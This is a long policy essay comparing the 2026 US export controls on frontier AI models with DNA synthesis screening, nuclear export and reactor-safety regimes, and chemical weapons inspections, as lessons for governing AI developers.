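The order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline on 12 June 2026 was an is-informed letter, which the Commerce Department normally uses for a suspicious customer or shipment. This one required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could use the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter: a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule about goods that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

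Both grounds were open to challenge. BIS had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the software itself stays where it is. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests some legislators thought BIS lacked it. A rule tied to particular countries was also an odd basis for a worldwide restriction. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Members of Congress also questioned Commerce about it in a letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

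Anthropic also complained about the process. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it wrote that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the security concern. It said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but under a statute and through a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. Cutting off every user was over-compliance on a very large scale, though the letter left Anthropic little choice.

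On 26 June Commerce let a list of named organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) described the original order of 12 June as part of an "ad hoc regulatory regime". On 30 June Commerce withdrew the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to a new evaluation of "diversion risks". He did not concede that the department had lacked authority, so another company could receive a similar letter.

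### A model's answers

A model's answer can matter more to a weapons programme than general access to the model. A separate article in Just Security argues that frontier models can probably generate technical information that US law already controls. It says the rules assume that one known party passes fixed information to another, whereas a model produces new answers on demand for users who may be anonymous. If a user abroad asks for a controlled design and the model supplies it, the developer might be the exporter, even though nobody at the company chose to send the design or knew it existed.

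One older rule does apply to services, barring Americans from knowingly supporting a foreign nuclear, chemical, biological or missile programme without a licence, even if they ship nothing controlled. A US AI developer would probably break this rule if it knew a customer was designing a biological weapon and kept answering the customer's questions. BIS has issued guidance on how controls of this kind can apply to helping Chinese companies train AI models.

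A developer that monitors its users closely is more likely to acquire the knowledge that makes it liable. Knowledge was also the difficulty in the biological cases that Anthropic reported in September 2026. The rule against deliberate ignorance reduces the incentive to avoid such knowledge, but it was written for salespeople who receive suspicious orders, and it is unclear what it requires of a company whose software answers millions of strangers a day.

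### Chips and the data centres that rent them out

Chips are easier to control because they are physical goods with a seller and a buyer. American rules already required a licence to send the most advanced ones to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent the same computing power from data centres in other countries. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, restricts this. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

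The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip capacity. By the standard formula, that is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so the rule covers operations much smaller than the largest AI data centres. A data centre that bought its chips for other customers also needs a licence before it starts supplying Chinese companies above the threshold. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to obtain one. BIS exempted systems that recommend products to shoppers or posts to social media users.

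BIS lists the development of "more effective weapons of mass destruction" among the uses it wants to prevent. To that end, it requires data centre operators, like toolmakers, to investigate their customers and trace who owns them. Operators do not have to find out whether a customer is training a model that could help with a weapon, and the rule does not require developers to limit a finished model's answers.

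### What an exporter can look up

A toolmaker starts from a list that officials wrote and can defend in public. An AI developer decides for itself which biology questions its classifier should block, and a rival may block fewer. A toolmaker unsure about an order can give the facts to the Bureau of Industry and Security, and if the bureau grants a licence, the government takes responsibility for the decision, provided the company told the truth. Anthropic has no comparable office to ask whether a particular foreign virologist should have the full model, so its staff must decide.

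The toolmaker can also estimate the penalty for a mistake and how much reporting it might reduce that penalty. California and the EU have set maximum fines for breaches of their AI laws, but no US regulator has published a penalty for an AI company that, in good faith, gives too much help to someone trying to build a weapon, or a reduction for reporting the mistake. For 18 days in June 2026, Anthropic could apply to a licensing authority, but no standard published before the launch specified which weakness in a model's safeguards would make a licence necessary.

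## How well has DNA synthesis screening by industry worked?

DNA synthesis companies make genetic material to order. A researcher sends in a sequence, the order of the chemical letters in a stretch of DNA, and receives the molecule by post, perhaps to develop a vaccine or a diagnostic test. But a customer could also order part of a deadly virus or the gene for a toxin. In 2002, scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook announced that they had built infectious poliovirus from its published sequence and commercially available DNA, and one of them described the work as a warning. No law specifically required companies to screen what they sold, so some started screening voluntarily. Like AI developers today, these private firms were deciding which scientists could have a dual-use product.

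### From order to shipment

Software first compares each order with databases of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Staff also confirm the customer's identity, look for a connection to a real laboratory or business, and search government lists of restricted parties, as exporters do. A customer who wants a sequence of concern should have a legitimate use for it.

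If the software finds a match, a biologist reviews it. Dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless relatives, so a match may mean very little. The reviewer can ask the customer about the project before the company decides whether to ship the order. The company can also report a suspicious order to the authorities, usually the FBI in the United States. Reporting is hard for companies because customers expect them to keep unpublished research confidential. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, note that companies are still working out how to balance reporting with confidentiality.

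### How competitors wrote a common standard

In June 2006 a reporter for the British newspaper The Guardian bought a short piece of smallpox DNA, chosen to be as harmless as possible, and had it delivered to a London address. The story embarrassed DNA manufacturers, who were already worried about the law. In 2004 the US Congress had made unauthorised synthesis of the smallpox virus a crime punishable by 25 years to life in prison. The law's definition of the virus arguably included the related virus used in the vaccine, and manufacturers feared that filling an ordinary order might assist a serious crime. That summer seven companies formed a consortium to agree on screening and to lobby for sensible regulation before anything went wrong. The consortium depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

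By 2009 companies were arguing about how much screening to pay for. An association founded by German firms wanted a human expert to examine the closest match for each order. GeneArt and DNA2.0, two of the largest manufacturers, proposed an automatic check against a selected list, which was faster and cheaper but less thorough. No regulator had the power to reject the proposal, but critics pointed out that many firms already screened more thoroughly, and by September the two companies had withdrawn it.

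In November 2009, GeneArt, DNA2.0, Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Together they made 80% of all synthesised genes, according to the trade magazine GEN. Their announcement, ATUM's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, set out a shared five-part protocol. Members promised to screen the complete sequence of every gene order against a common database of regulated pathogens and at least one public reference database. They also agreed to check customers, keep records, refuse or report suspect orders, and comply with laws on exports and pathogens.

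Before joining the consortium, a company has to demonstrate that it can screen orders. The consortium had 23 members by 2022 but did not require them to be tested again, as EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) points out. A member whose screening deteriorated could therefore keep its place unless somebody noticed.

The consortium still represents most of the world's gene synthesis capacity, according to AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026). Its members include the large Chinese providers BGI and Tsingke Biotech, although China has no national screening policy. Market share indicates how many ordinary orders are screened, but it overstates security because a person with bad intentions needs only one company that does not screen.

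### Who paid, and who could charge less

The companies that screened orders paid for it themselves. Review by biologists was the most expensive part, and as the price of synthetic DNA fell, each order brought in less revenue to pay for it. Screening gave companies some protection in return, because selling to the wrong customer could ruin their reputation or expose them to a lawsuit. But that benefit was uncertain, and they had to pay reviewers every month regardless.

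A company outside the consortium could skip the review and offer a lower price or faster delivery. Honest customers had some reason to accept, since all they personally got from screening was questions and delays. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that by 2024 the major providers commonly screened orders but smaller ones did so inconsistently. The White House acknowledged in the preamble to its November 2026 screening policy that responsible firms have had to compete against firms that skip safeguards, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit.

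### What happened when outsiders tested it

An IGSC working group set out to build a standard set of test sequences for measuring the quality of screening. *Progress And Prospects For a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* explains that accuracy is difficult to assess because biological risks are broad and ambiguously defined. Two experts may disagree about whether a particular order should set off an alarm.

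The most worrying result comes from a purchase test that Rey Edison, Shay Toner and the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt published in 2024. In October 2023, with the FBI's knowledge, they ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people, from 38 providers. They lightly disguised the orders and placed them on behalf of an organisation that did no laboratory work. Thirty-six of the providers, including members of the IGSC, shipped the fragments.

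Some of the 36 companies may have recognised the virus and sent the fragments anyway, because the individual fragments were legal to sell. That would still be worrying, since it would mean somebody approved a customer with no laboratory. At any company whose software missed the fragments, the sequence check failed. The test covered only one virus, and it probably overstates how often providers would miss a careless buyer, because the team had prepared the orders to escape notice. It is still strong evidence that membership of a voluntary industry group did not guarantee effective screening.

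A study in *Science* in October 2025 tested the screening software rather than the companies. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft, working with several screening developers and DNA providers, used AI tools to redesign 72 toxins and other proteins of concern. They ran more than 70,000 DNA sequences for the altered versions through four screening programs. The programs were good at detecting the natural proteins but missed many of the redesigned ones.

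After the developers repaired their software, the programs caught an average of about 97% of the sequences that the researchers predicted were most likely to keep their harmful function. The researchers did not make any of the proteins, so they could not establish how many would have worked. They warned developers and providers confidentially before publishing, and placed the most sensitive data with IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit that decides which researchers may see it.

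This was a good outcome for an industry with few legal duties to cooperate. But a repair helps only at companies that screen orders and install it. AI is also still improving, and Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, warn that many current screening protocols may be inadequate without further repairs. They work for Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects. Its targets for 2030 are for more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. The purchase test suggests that the second target is a long way off.

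AI developers may be able to help screeners directly. Google DeepMind has built a proof of concept for marking proteins designed by its AI tools in a way that preserves their function, and NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* presents this as a possible aid to DNA providers. Such a mark would help only with proteins from cooperative developers, so it has the same weakness as the consortium.

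### From guidance to a condition of funding

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued its first screening guidance in 2010. Officials made it voluntary so that they could update it more easily than a law and would not need to create a regulator. HHS broadened the guidance in 2023. According to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from HHS's emergency preparedness office (ASPR), the guidance recommends that both customers and providers keep records when they transfer sequences of concern. It also covers makers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory produce its own DNA.

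The White House's April 2024 Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening required anyone receiving federal funding for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines from suppliers that followed it. The framework relied mostly on suppliers to report their own compliance.

President Trump ordered agencies in May 2025 to revise or replace the framework. They missed his deadline by 15 months. In the meantime, nobody could be sure which rules applied, and companies that had invested in compliance could not know whether their customers still needed it. According to a 2026 California Legislature analysis, the order did not explicitly rescind the framework, but Pennsylvania State University described it on its website as paused.

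The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026. Federally funded researchers will have to buy from approved suppliers, which must check customers, report flagged orders and screen every order above a short minimum length with a verified system. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will verify those systems and test suppliers by posing as an adversary. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that HHS will publish the list of approved suppliers. Benchtop machines will have to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

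Most of the penalties fall on the buyer. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for further funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. A supplier that serves only private customers can ignore the policy without risking anything. The administration or a successor can also rewrite the policy, and NIST's part in it is "subject to the availability of funding".

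Scientists cautiously welcomed the policy in comments reported by 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress, but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much in so little time. Esvelt thought the policy would make misuse harder and hoped it would lead companies to screen every customer, including those outside its scope. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that it covers new benchtop machines but not the many already in laboratories. She regards screening as one measure among several and would spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

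### S. 3741 would cover the whole US market

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) on 29 January 2026. It would apply to anyone who makes and sells synthetic DNA to people in the United States, or who sells them machines for making it, whether or not the buyer receives federal funding. The Secretary of Commerce would have a year to write binding rules and would have to review them at least every two years.

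Under those rules, providers would screen orders against an official list and verify each customer's identity and legitimacy. Auditors would check whether companies had screened orders properly, and testers would send adversarial orders at random intervals. A company that failed would get a grace period to correct the problem and could then lose its certified status. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop a violation or award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual and $750,000 against a company.

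Random testing would correct the main weakness in the IGSC's system, which tests a company only once, when it joins. The bill would also let a provider with an ambiguous screening result ask the Commerce Department for technical help instead of deciding alone, an option AI developers might want too. Universities and other established customers could get faster reviews, and the department would exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks.

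Congress has not passed the bill. A related House bill, H.R. 10197, was introduced on 31 August 2026 and went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026). Either bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. NTI wants the sponsors to combine the two and get the combined bill enacted early in the next Congress.

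### California's law and its fixed date

California's legislature had already passed a bill on gene synthesis, AB 70, in 2021. According to the enrolled text in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, recipients of state resources could have bought synthetic genes only from IGSC members or from companies the state had verified. The governor vetoed the bill that October. Under the bill, companies could have sought state verification instead of joining the IGSC, but the IGSC, a private association, would still have had a say in which of its members' competitors could sell to public laboratories.

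The next attempt, AB 1864, relies instead on a government document, the 2024 federal framework. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026), prohibits a provider from making synthetic DNA in California, or selling or delivering it to a customer there, unless the provider follows the framework and posts a public statement that it does. Makers of benchtop machines have the same duties. The law makes compulsory anything the framework says a company "should" do. The text sets no start date, so the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 under the state's usual rule. Parts of the framework that were due to begin on or after 13 October 2026 will not be binding in California until 13 October 2027.

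Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $5,000 per day of violation, or about $1.8 million over a year. The law provides for no inspectors or tests and relies on companies to describe themselves accurately, so the Attorney General would need a complaint, a leak or another purchase test to discover a false statement.

AB 1864 also specifies the September 2024 version of the framework and excludes any successor unless the legislature amends the law. This protects California from a weaker federal standard. But the federal government replaced the framework 36 days after Newsom signed, so from January the state will enforce the old version. A provider with customers in California and customers with federal grants will have to comply with both the old framework and its replacement.

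Outside the United States, the European Union has gone furthest toward requiring screening. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require screening by every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU. Mehta and Hopkins, whose survey is current to early 2026, expect adoption in 2027. The United Kingdom published voluntary guidance in October 2024 but has no comparable way to enforce it. New Zealand has a bill that would require screening, but a dispute over its provisions on genetically modified organisms has stalled it.

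| Measure | Who must comply | How anyone checks | Maximum consequence | Position in the latest sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal policy | Researchers with federal life sciences funding, and suppliers that want their business | NIST verifies screening systems and tests suppliers | Loss of funding and up to five years' ineligibility | In force by stages until October 2027 |
| S. 3741 | Anyone selling synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to US customers | Audits and random adversarial tests | $750,000 in damages for a company | Not passed |
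| California's AB 1864 | Providers and manufacturers that produce or sell in the state | Public statements of compliance | $5,000 a day | Signed, with effect from 1 January 2027 |
| EU Biotech Act | Businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | Risk-based audits by member states | 5% of worldwide annual revenue | Proposed |
| UK guidance | Nobody is bound | No formal check | None | Published October 2024 |

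### Why responsible providers asked for regulation

In June 2026 an open letter urged Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory. The signatories included the leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Twist and Ginkgo, two US biotechnology companies, had already endorsed screening bills.

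The signatories have commercial reasons to support a screening law. A company that already pays for screening loses little when the law requires it, while cheaper rivals that don't screen lose their price advantage. In the letter, the signatories also asked for a consistent national standard instead of conflicting state laws. California's attachment to the 2024 framework is a good example of this problem. The whole industry would also suffer if a careless provider's DNA turned up in an attack, a risk the founders of the first consortium recognized in 2006.

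A rule that suits large companies deserves some suspicion, because they can spread the cost of compliance over more orders, and a badly designed law could protect them from small competitors. Mehta and Hopkins recognise this danger of regulatory capture. They recommend public NIST standards and a larger market in outside screening services, so that small providers need not build their own systems. Small providers would still have to pay for those services, but probably less than for their own systems.

 

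The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also signed the letter. They had a sound reason to, because a DNA provider may stop someone whom an AI classifier has failed to stop. The letter is therefore good evidence that AI executives want a second barrier. It is only weak evidence that they would accept similar audits themselves, because they were asking for rules on another industry, which placed no burden on their own companies.

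### What carries over to AI

The consortium wrote a workable standard long before any legislature did. Its protocol closely resembles the HHS guidance, and federal officials have now based mandatory checks on the same basic steps. AI developers also have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and could agree on a common standard in the same way.

They could not impose it on a company that did not join. The operator in the chikungunya case turned to a competitor's model, much as a DNA customer refused by one supplier can try another. Members also need testing after they join. Anyone can place a DNA order, which made the 1918 influenza test possible, and outsiders can test a public AI service in a similar way. But outsiders could not have found Anthropic's eleven-month gap this way, because it affected platforms that only contractors could use.

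The comparison with AI fails because DNA orders are easier to inspect. A company can examine a whole order before shipping it. The customer has to supply a delivery address, and a biologist can hold the order while asking questions. An AI model answers within seconds, and the danger of an answer may depend on a project spread over thousands of messages. There is no agreed database of dangerous answers to check against, and there are far too many doubtful exchanges for experts to review them all.

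DNA screeners are starting to have to make uncertain judgements, as AI classifiers already do about ordinary language. After the *Science* study, screeners can rely less on resemblance to known sequences and have to judge what a new sequence might do. S. 3741 would have NIST do research on models that predict a sequence's function.

Benchtop synthesisers are a closer parallel to open weights, because the manufacturer supplies the machine and does not see how it is used. The new federal policy requires authorisation for each job on new machines and encourages manufacturers to buy back older ones or offer trade-ins, but neither remedy would work for published weights.

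## Whom do nuclear and chemical companies answer to?

A nuclear vendor needs its own government's permission to sell a reactor abroad, and a chemical manufacturer may have to open its plant to international inspectors. Both have much less freedom than DNA providers, which screened orders for years without a regulator checking their work.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a group of governments

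The 48 participants in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) are governments, not companies. They first met in 1975, a year after India exploded a nuclear device and showed that a country could misuse technology supplied for peaceful purposes. The NSG has no treaty or secretariat and makes decisions by consensus. Its participants agree on guidelines but do not approve or refuse sales as a group. The guidelines are not legally binding, and each government applies them through its own export laws.

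The guidelines grew out of a gap in the NPT. The treaty makes safeguards a condition of exporting "especially designed or prepared" nuclear equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state but does not define that phrase. From 1971, fifteen supplier states met informally in Vienna under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to agree on a definition. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), they also wanted conditions that would allow "fair commercial competition", since a strict supplier could otherwise lose sales to a lax one. They produced the "trigger list", so called because exporting anything on it triggers a safeguards requirement.

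The NSG adopted this list and added conditions. A non-nuclear-weapon state that wants a listed item must now accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities. Its government must also promise to protect the item physically, not to use it for an explosive, and to ask the supplier's government before passing on certain sensitive items.

Participants also tell one another when they refuse to export dual-use goods, and they consult the refusing government before approving a similar sale. This arrangement, which AI developers lack, makes it harder for a buyer refused by one country to get the goods from another.

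### How a reactor sale works

Before an American vendor can export a reactor, the US government must have a nuclear cooperation agreement with the buyer's government. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026) lists nine conditions that US law sets for such agreements. For example, safeguards on what the United States supplies must continue permanently, and the buyer needs American consent to enrich or reprocess the material. If the buyer tests a nuclear explosive or ends its safeguards agreement, the United States may demand its material and equipment back. Congress has 90 days of continuous session to review an agreement and can pass a law to block it.

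The vendor also needs an export licence for the reactor from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), because the agreement does not authorise any particular sale. The Department of Energy controls the technical knowledge and assistance that go with the reactor. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Export licensing criteria* require the NRC to check that safeguards will apply, physical security is adequate and the export will not harm US defence and security. If the NRC finds that an export does not meet the legal criteria, the President can authorise it anyway, but must explain the decision to Congress, which then has time to object.

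After delivery, the vendor has little control over the reactor, but the IAEA can keep checking its fuel. The buyer's government keeps accounts of its nuclear material and reports them to the agency. Inspectors count fuel assemblies, compare what they find with the accounts, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits.

These routine inspections cover only places where a state has nuclear material. In the early 1990s, discoveries in Iraq and North Korea showed how easily a government could hide work elsewhere. The IAEA therefore introduced a stronger agreement in 1997, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit other sites, such as centrifuge workshops, and take environmental samples. The Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that campaigns against the spread of weapons, counts 144 states that have ratified an Additional Protocol.

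Governments can also choose weaker terms. In July 2026, the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a cooperation agreement that could allow the Saudis to enrich uranium and does not require the Additional Protocol. Instead, the IAEA would apply extra checks only at sites where the two countries cooperate. The Trump administration considers this an adequate substitute, but the Arms Control Association seems right to argue that checks at those sites could not give assurance against secret work elsewhere.

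The Saudi agreement shows that a licensing system does not guarantee strict decisions. Two side letters are also secret. But the administration had to defend its choice, because the law required it to send Congress the agreement's text and an assessment of the proliferation risk.

### The reactor vendors' own code

Beyond weapons and security, export laws set few rules for how a vendor should treat a customer. In October 2008, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, brought reactor vendors together to write common standards. Eleven companies helped draft them over three years and seven rounds of talks. The companies published the Nuclear Power Plant Exporters' Principles of Conduct on 15 September 2011, after delaying them to include early lessons from the Fukushima accident that March.

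Vendors from Canada, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States adopted the principles of conduct. Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *World's leading nuclear power companies adopt principles of conduct* (2011) lists ten adopters, including Areva, Toshiba, Westinghouse and Russia's Atomstroyexport. The state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation helped draft the principles but did not adopt them. Saudi Arabia has since invited it and three other companies to bid for the country's first power reactors.

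The principles cover safety, security, the environment, compensation for accidents, nonproliferation and ethics. In the version by the Nuclear Power Plant and Reactor Exporters (2015), each vendor undertakes, on nonproliferation, to:

- export only in line with its own country's laws;
- favour reactor designs that are hard to misuse, and plan for IAEA safeguards when designing a plant;
- seek the customer's commitment to keep proper accounts of nuclear material;
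- tell its government, and other vendors where appropriate, about serious concerns over what it has supplied;
- consult its government and follow instructions if, for example, the customer's country leaves the NPT, tests a nuclear device or blocks IAEA inspectors.

The vendors also "welcome" agreements between governments that require the Additional Protocol, but they do not promise to refuse a sale without one. A vendor could therefore comply fully with the code and still sell a reactor under the Saudi agreement.

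Under the code, vendors should judge for themselves, before signing a contract, whether the customer's country can run a safe nuclear programme and compensate accident victims. They make no such commitment to judge whether the country might want a bomb. They left that question to governments, which have intelligence services and can answer to voters for the decision. AI developers answer the equivalent question themselves when they decide which laboratories are too risky to serve.

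#### Review, and what became of the code

Each company was to apply the principles through its own internal procedures and discuss progress at periodic meetings. At the launch, Carnegie's Ariel Levite said that the vendors would soon take over running the process day to day, and that peer review and publicity would subject them to scrutiny. Carnegie was still chairing at the fourth review meeting, in Toronto in September 2013, where the companies updated one another on their work and heard from outside experts, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *World's Leading Nuclear Power Plant Exporting Companies Hold Fourth Meeting to Review* (2013). The account mentions no outside audit, company scores or penalties. A Chinese vendor that was considering joining attended as an observer, but it is not on the final list of adopters.

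Competition law limited what the companies could discuss, so lawyers attended every meeting between vendors to keep commercially sensitive information out of the talks. A frank discussion of a doubtful customer might easily have revealed such information, and AI developers that want to discuss users with each other could face the same difficulty.

Carnegie suspended the project in 2016, when it listed twelve adopters. In 2020, the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade body, reported that Toshiba, Hitachi-GE and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries still intended to follow the principles. But without the review meetings, outsiders have little way to tell whether a company follows them.

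A voluntary code adds little to weapons control where a vendor already needs a licence. The law covers the most important decision, whether to sell, and officials can punish violations. The code's useful additions concern matters that a licensing officer sees late or not at all, such as designing a plant so that inspectors can easily monitor it, or warning the government after the sale. These were good ideas, but under the code's own terms they create "no legal duty", and the review process did not outlast its sponsor.

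### Why self-regulation worked better for reactor safety

The strongest example of self-regulation in the nuclear industry is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which deals with the safety of American power plants, not weapons. US utilities founded it in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission had urged the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. Every company that operates commercial reactors in the United States belongs to INPO.

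About every two years, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. INPO staff and experienced people from other plants watch the control room, follow maintenance crews and interview workers. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the grades from the public but presents them at a meeting of the industry's chief executives, so those whose plants are poorly run are embarrassed in front of their peers.

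A bad grade can also raise a plant's insurance premiums. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company that insures the plants against damage, considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums, and it requires the operators it insures to belong to INPO. The operators, whom the political scientist Joseph Rees called *Hostages of Each Other* in the title of his 1994 book on INPO, have another financial reason to watch one another. If a major accident exhausts one plant's liability insurance, federal law makes every reactor operator in the country contribute to the compensation.

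The NRC backs up INPO with inspectors at every plant and the power to order a reactor to shut down. For example, INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant's owner did not correct the problems. In March 1987, the NRC closed the plant after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then bluntly blamed senior management, and the company's two top executives left the following year. Peer pressure had failed on its own, but it had much more force once the shutdown had cut off the plant's earnings.

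American plants became more reliable after 1979, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules in the same period, so their effects are hard to separate. Both organizations have also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole most of the way through the reactor's steel lid. Neither organization had noticed the damage as it developed.

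INPO has advantages that the exporters' principles lacked. Its members pay for permanent staff, its reviewers inspect plants in person, and a poor review has consequences. Its members also rarely compete for the same customers, so they can share embarrassing information without losing much business. AI developers compete directly, and no insurer or law makes all of them pay if one company's model helps someone build a weapon.

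### How inspectors enter private chemical plants

Under the CWC, international inspectors check private companies to verify compliance with a weapons treaty. Neither INPO nor the reactor vendors' code does this. The OPCW's inspectors visit factories that make plastics, pesticides, dyes and medicines, and most of these factories have never had any connection with weapons.

A chemical company starts by declaring what it makes. The CWC sorts the chemicals of most concern into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers weapons agents and closely related chemicals with almost no peaceful use, and the treaty allows only tiny amounts for purposes such as medical research and protection. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, while industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War that manufacturers now use to make plastics.

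Companies must also declare plants that make large amounts of many ordinary organic chemicals, because a government could convert some of those plants to weapons production. The usual threshold is 200 tonnes a year. Each company reports to its country's National Authority or another government office, which passes the information to the OPCW. American companies report to BIS, which also licenses exports.

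The OPCW selects plants for inspection partly at random and partly by the risk they present. Its rules vary with the type of plant:

| Type of plant | Minimum notice | Normal maximum length | Inspections in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 chemicals | 48 hours | 4 days | 42 |
| Schedule 3 chemicals | 5 days | 1 day | 19 |
| Other organic chemicals | 5 days | 1 day | 169 |

The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections in 2019, including 11 at Schedule 1 facilities. That was the last full year before the pandemic disrupted travel. It has made more than 4,000 industry inspections since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997.

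#### A visit to a plant

The OPCW notifies the government of an inspection, and the government tells the company and sends officials to accompany the inspectors. In the United States, if the owner refuses entry, the government can ask a court for a warrant. Managers first explain the site's layout, products and safety rules. The inspectors then tour the declared plant and check whether its equipment matches its stated purpose. They may also examine production and sales records, particularly for Schedule 2 chemicals, to see whether the quantities are consistent.

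The inspectors' main concern is whether the plant is secretly making Schedule 1 chemicals. If they want a sample, company staff can take it while the inspectors watch. Before leaving, the inspectors give the government their preliminary findings, and the two sides try to resolve any uncertainty. Most problems found are mistakes in declarations.

Some sites are rarely inspected. The last category in the table has more than 4,000 sites, so at the 2019 rate an average site would be inspected about once every 25 years. Inspectors also mostly visit declared plants. A challenge inspection could cover an undeclared site, but another state has to request it. Routine inspections are therefore much better at keeping honest companies careful than at finding hidden factories.

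#### Trade secrets, and why industry agreed

Chemical companies worried that inspectors would carry their formulas and production methods to competitors, so negotiators added an annex on confidentiality to the treaty. Inspectors may ask only for information they need to verify compliance with the treaty. They sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave the OPCW, and a commission handles disputes over leaks.

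A company can also protect secrets during the visit. It may cover equipment unrelated to the inspection, or let inspectors read a sensitive document without taking a copy. The OPCW's instruments can analyse a sample in a "blinded" mode, which shows whether it contains chemicals relevant to the treaty but hides the rest of its composition.

Industry groups helped design these rules. Representatives of American, European and Japanese manufacturers advised the negotiators during the 1980s, and companies let governments rehearse inspections at working plants. At a conference in Canberra in 1989, industry representatives publicly supported a ban. The companies had reputations to repair, since Iraq had built its chemical weapons with the help of Western suppliers. They also expected governments to regulate them anyway and preferred rules they could accept.

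Large exporters also had a financial reason to accept inspections under the CWC, since an occasional inspection cost them less than losing foreign customers. The treaty restricts sales of scheduled chemicals to countries that haven't joined. When the US Senate debated ratification in 1997, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American industry group, warned that staying out could cost its members up to $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved the treaty that April.

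### Which of these conditions AI shares

Nuclear and chemical inspectors can compare a company's records with its physical material and ask about discrepancies, such as a missing fuel assembly or an unexplained tonne of a precursor. AI chips can be counted in the same way, but anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them without leaving a gap in the inventory. Developers keep records of what users ask, which an inspector could read, but these are more sensitive than a factory's production log because they contain customers' private messages as well as the company's own secrets.

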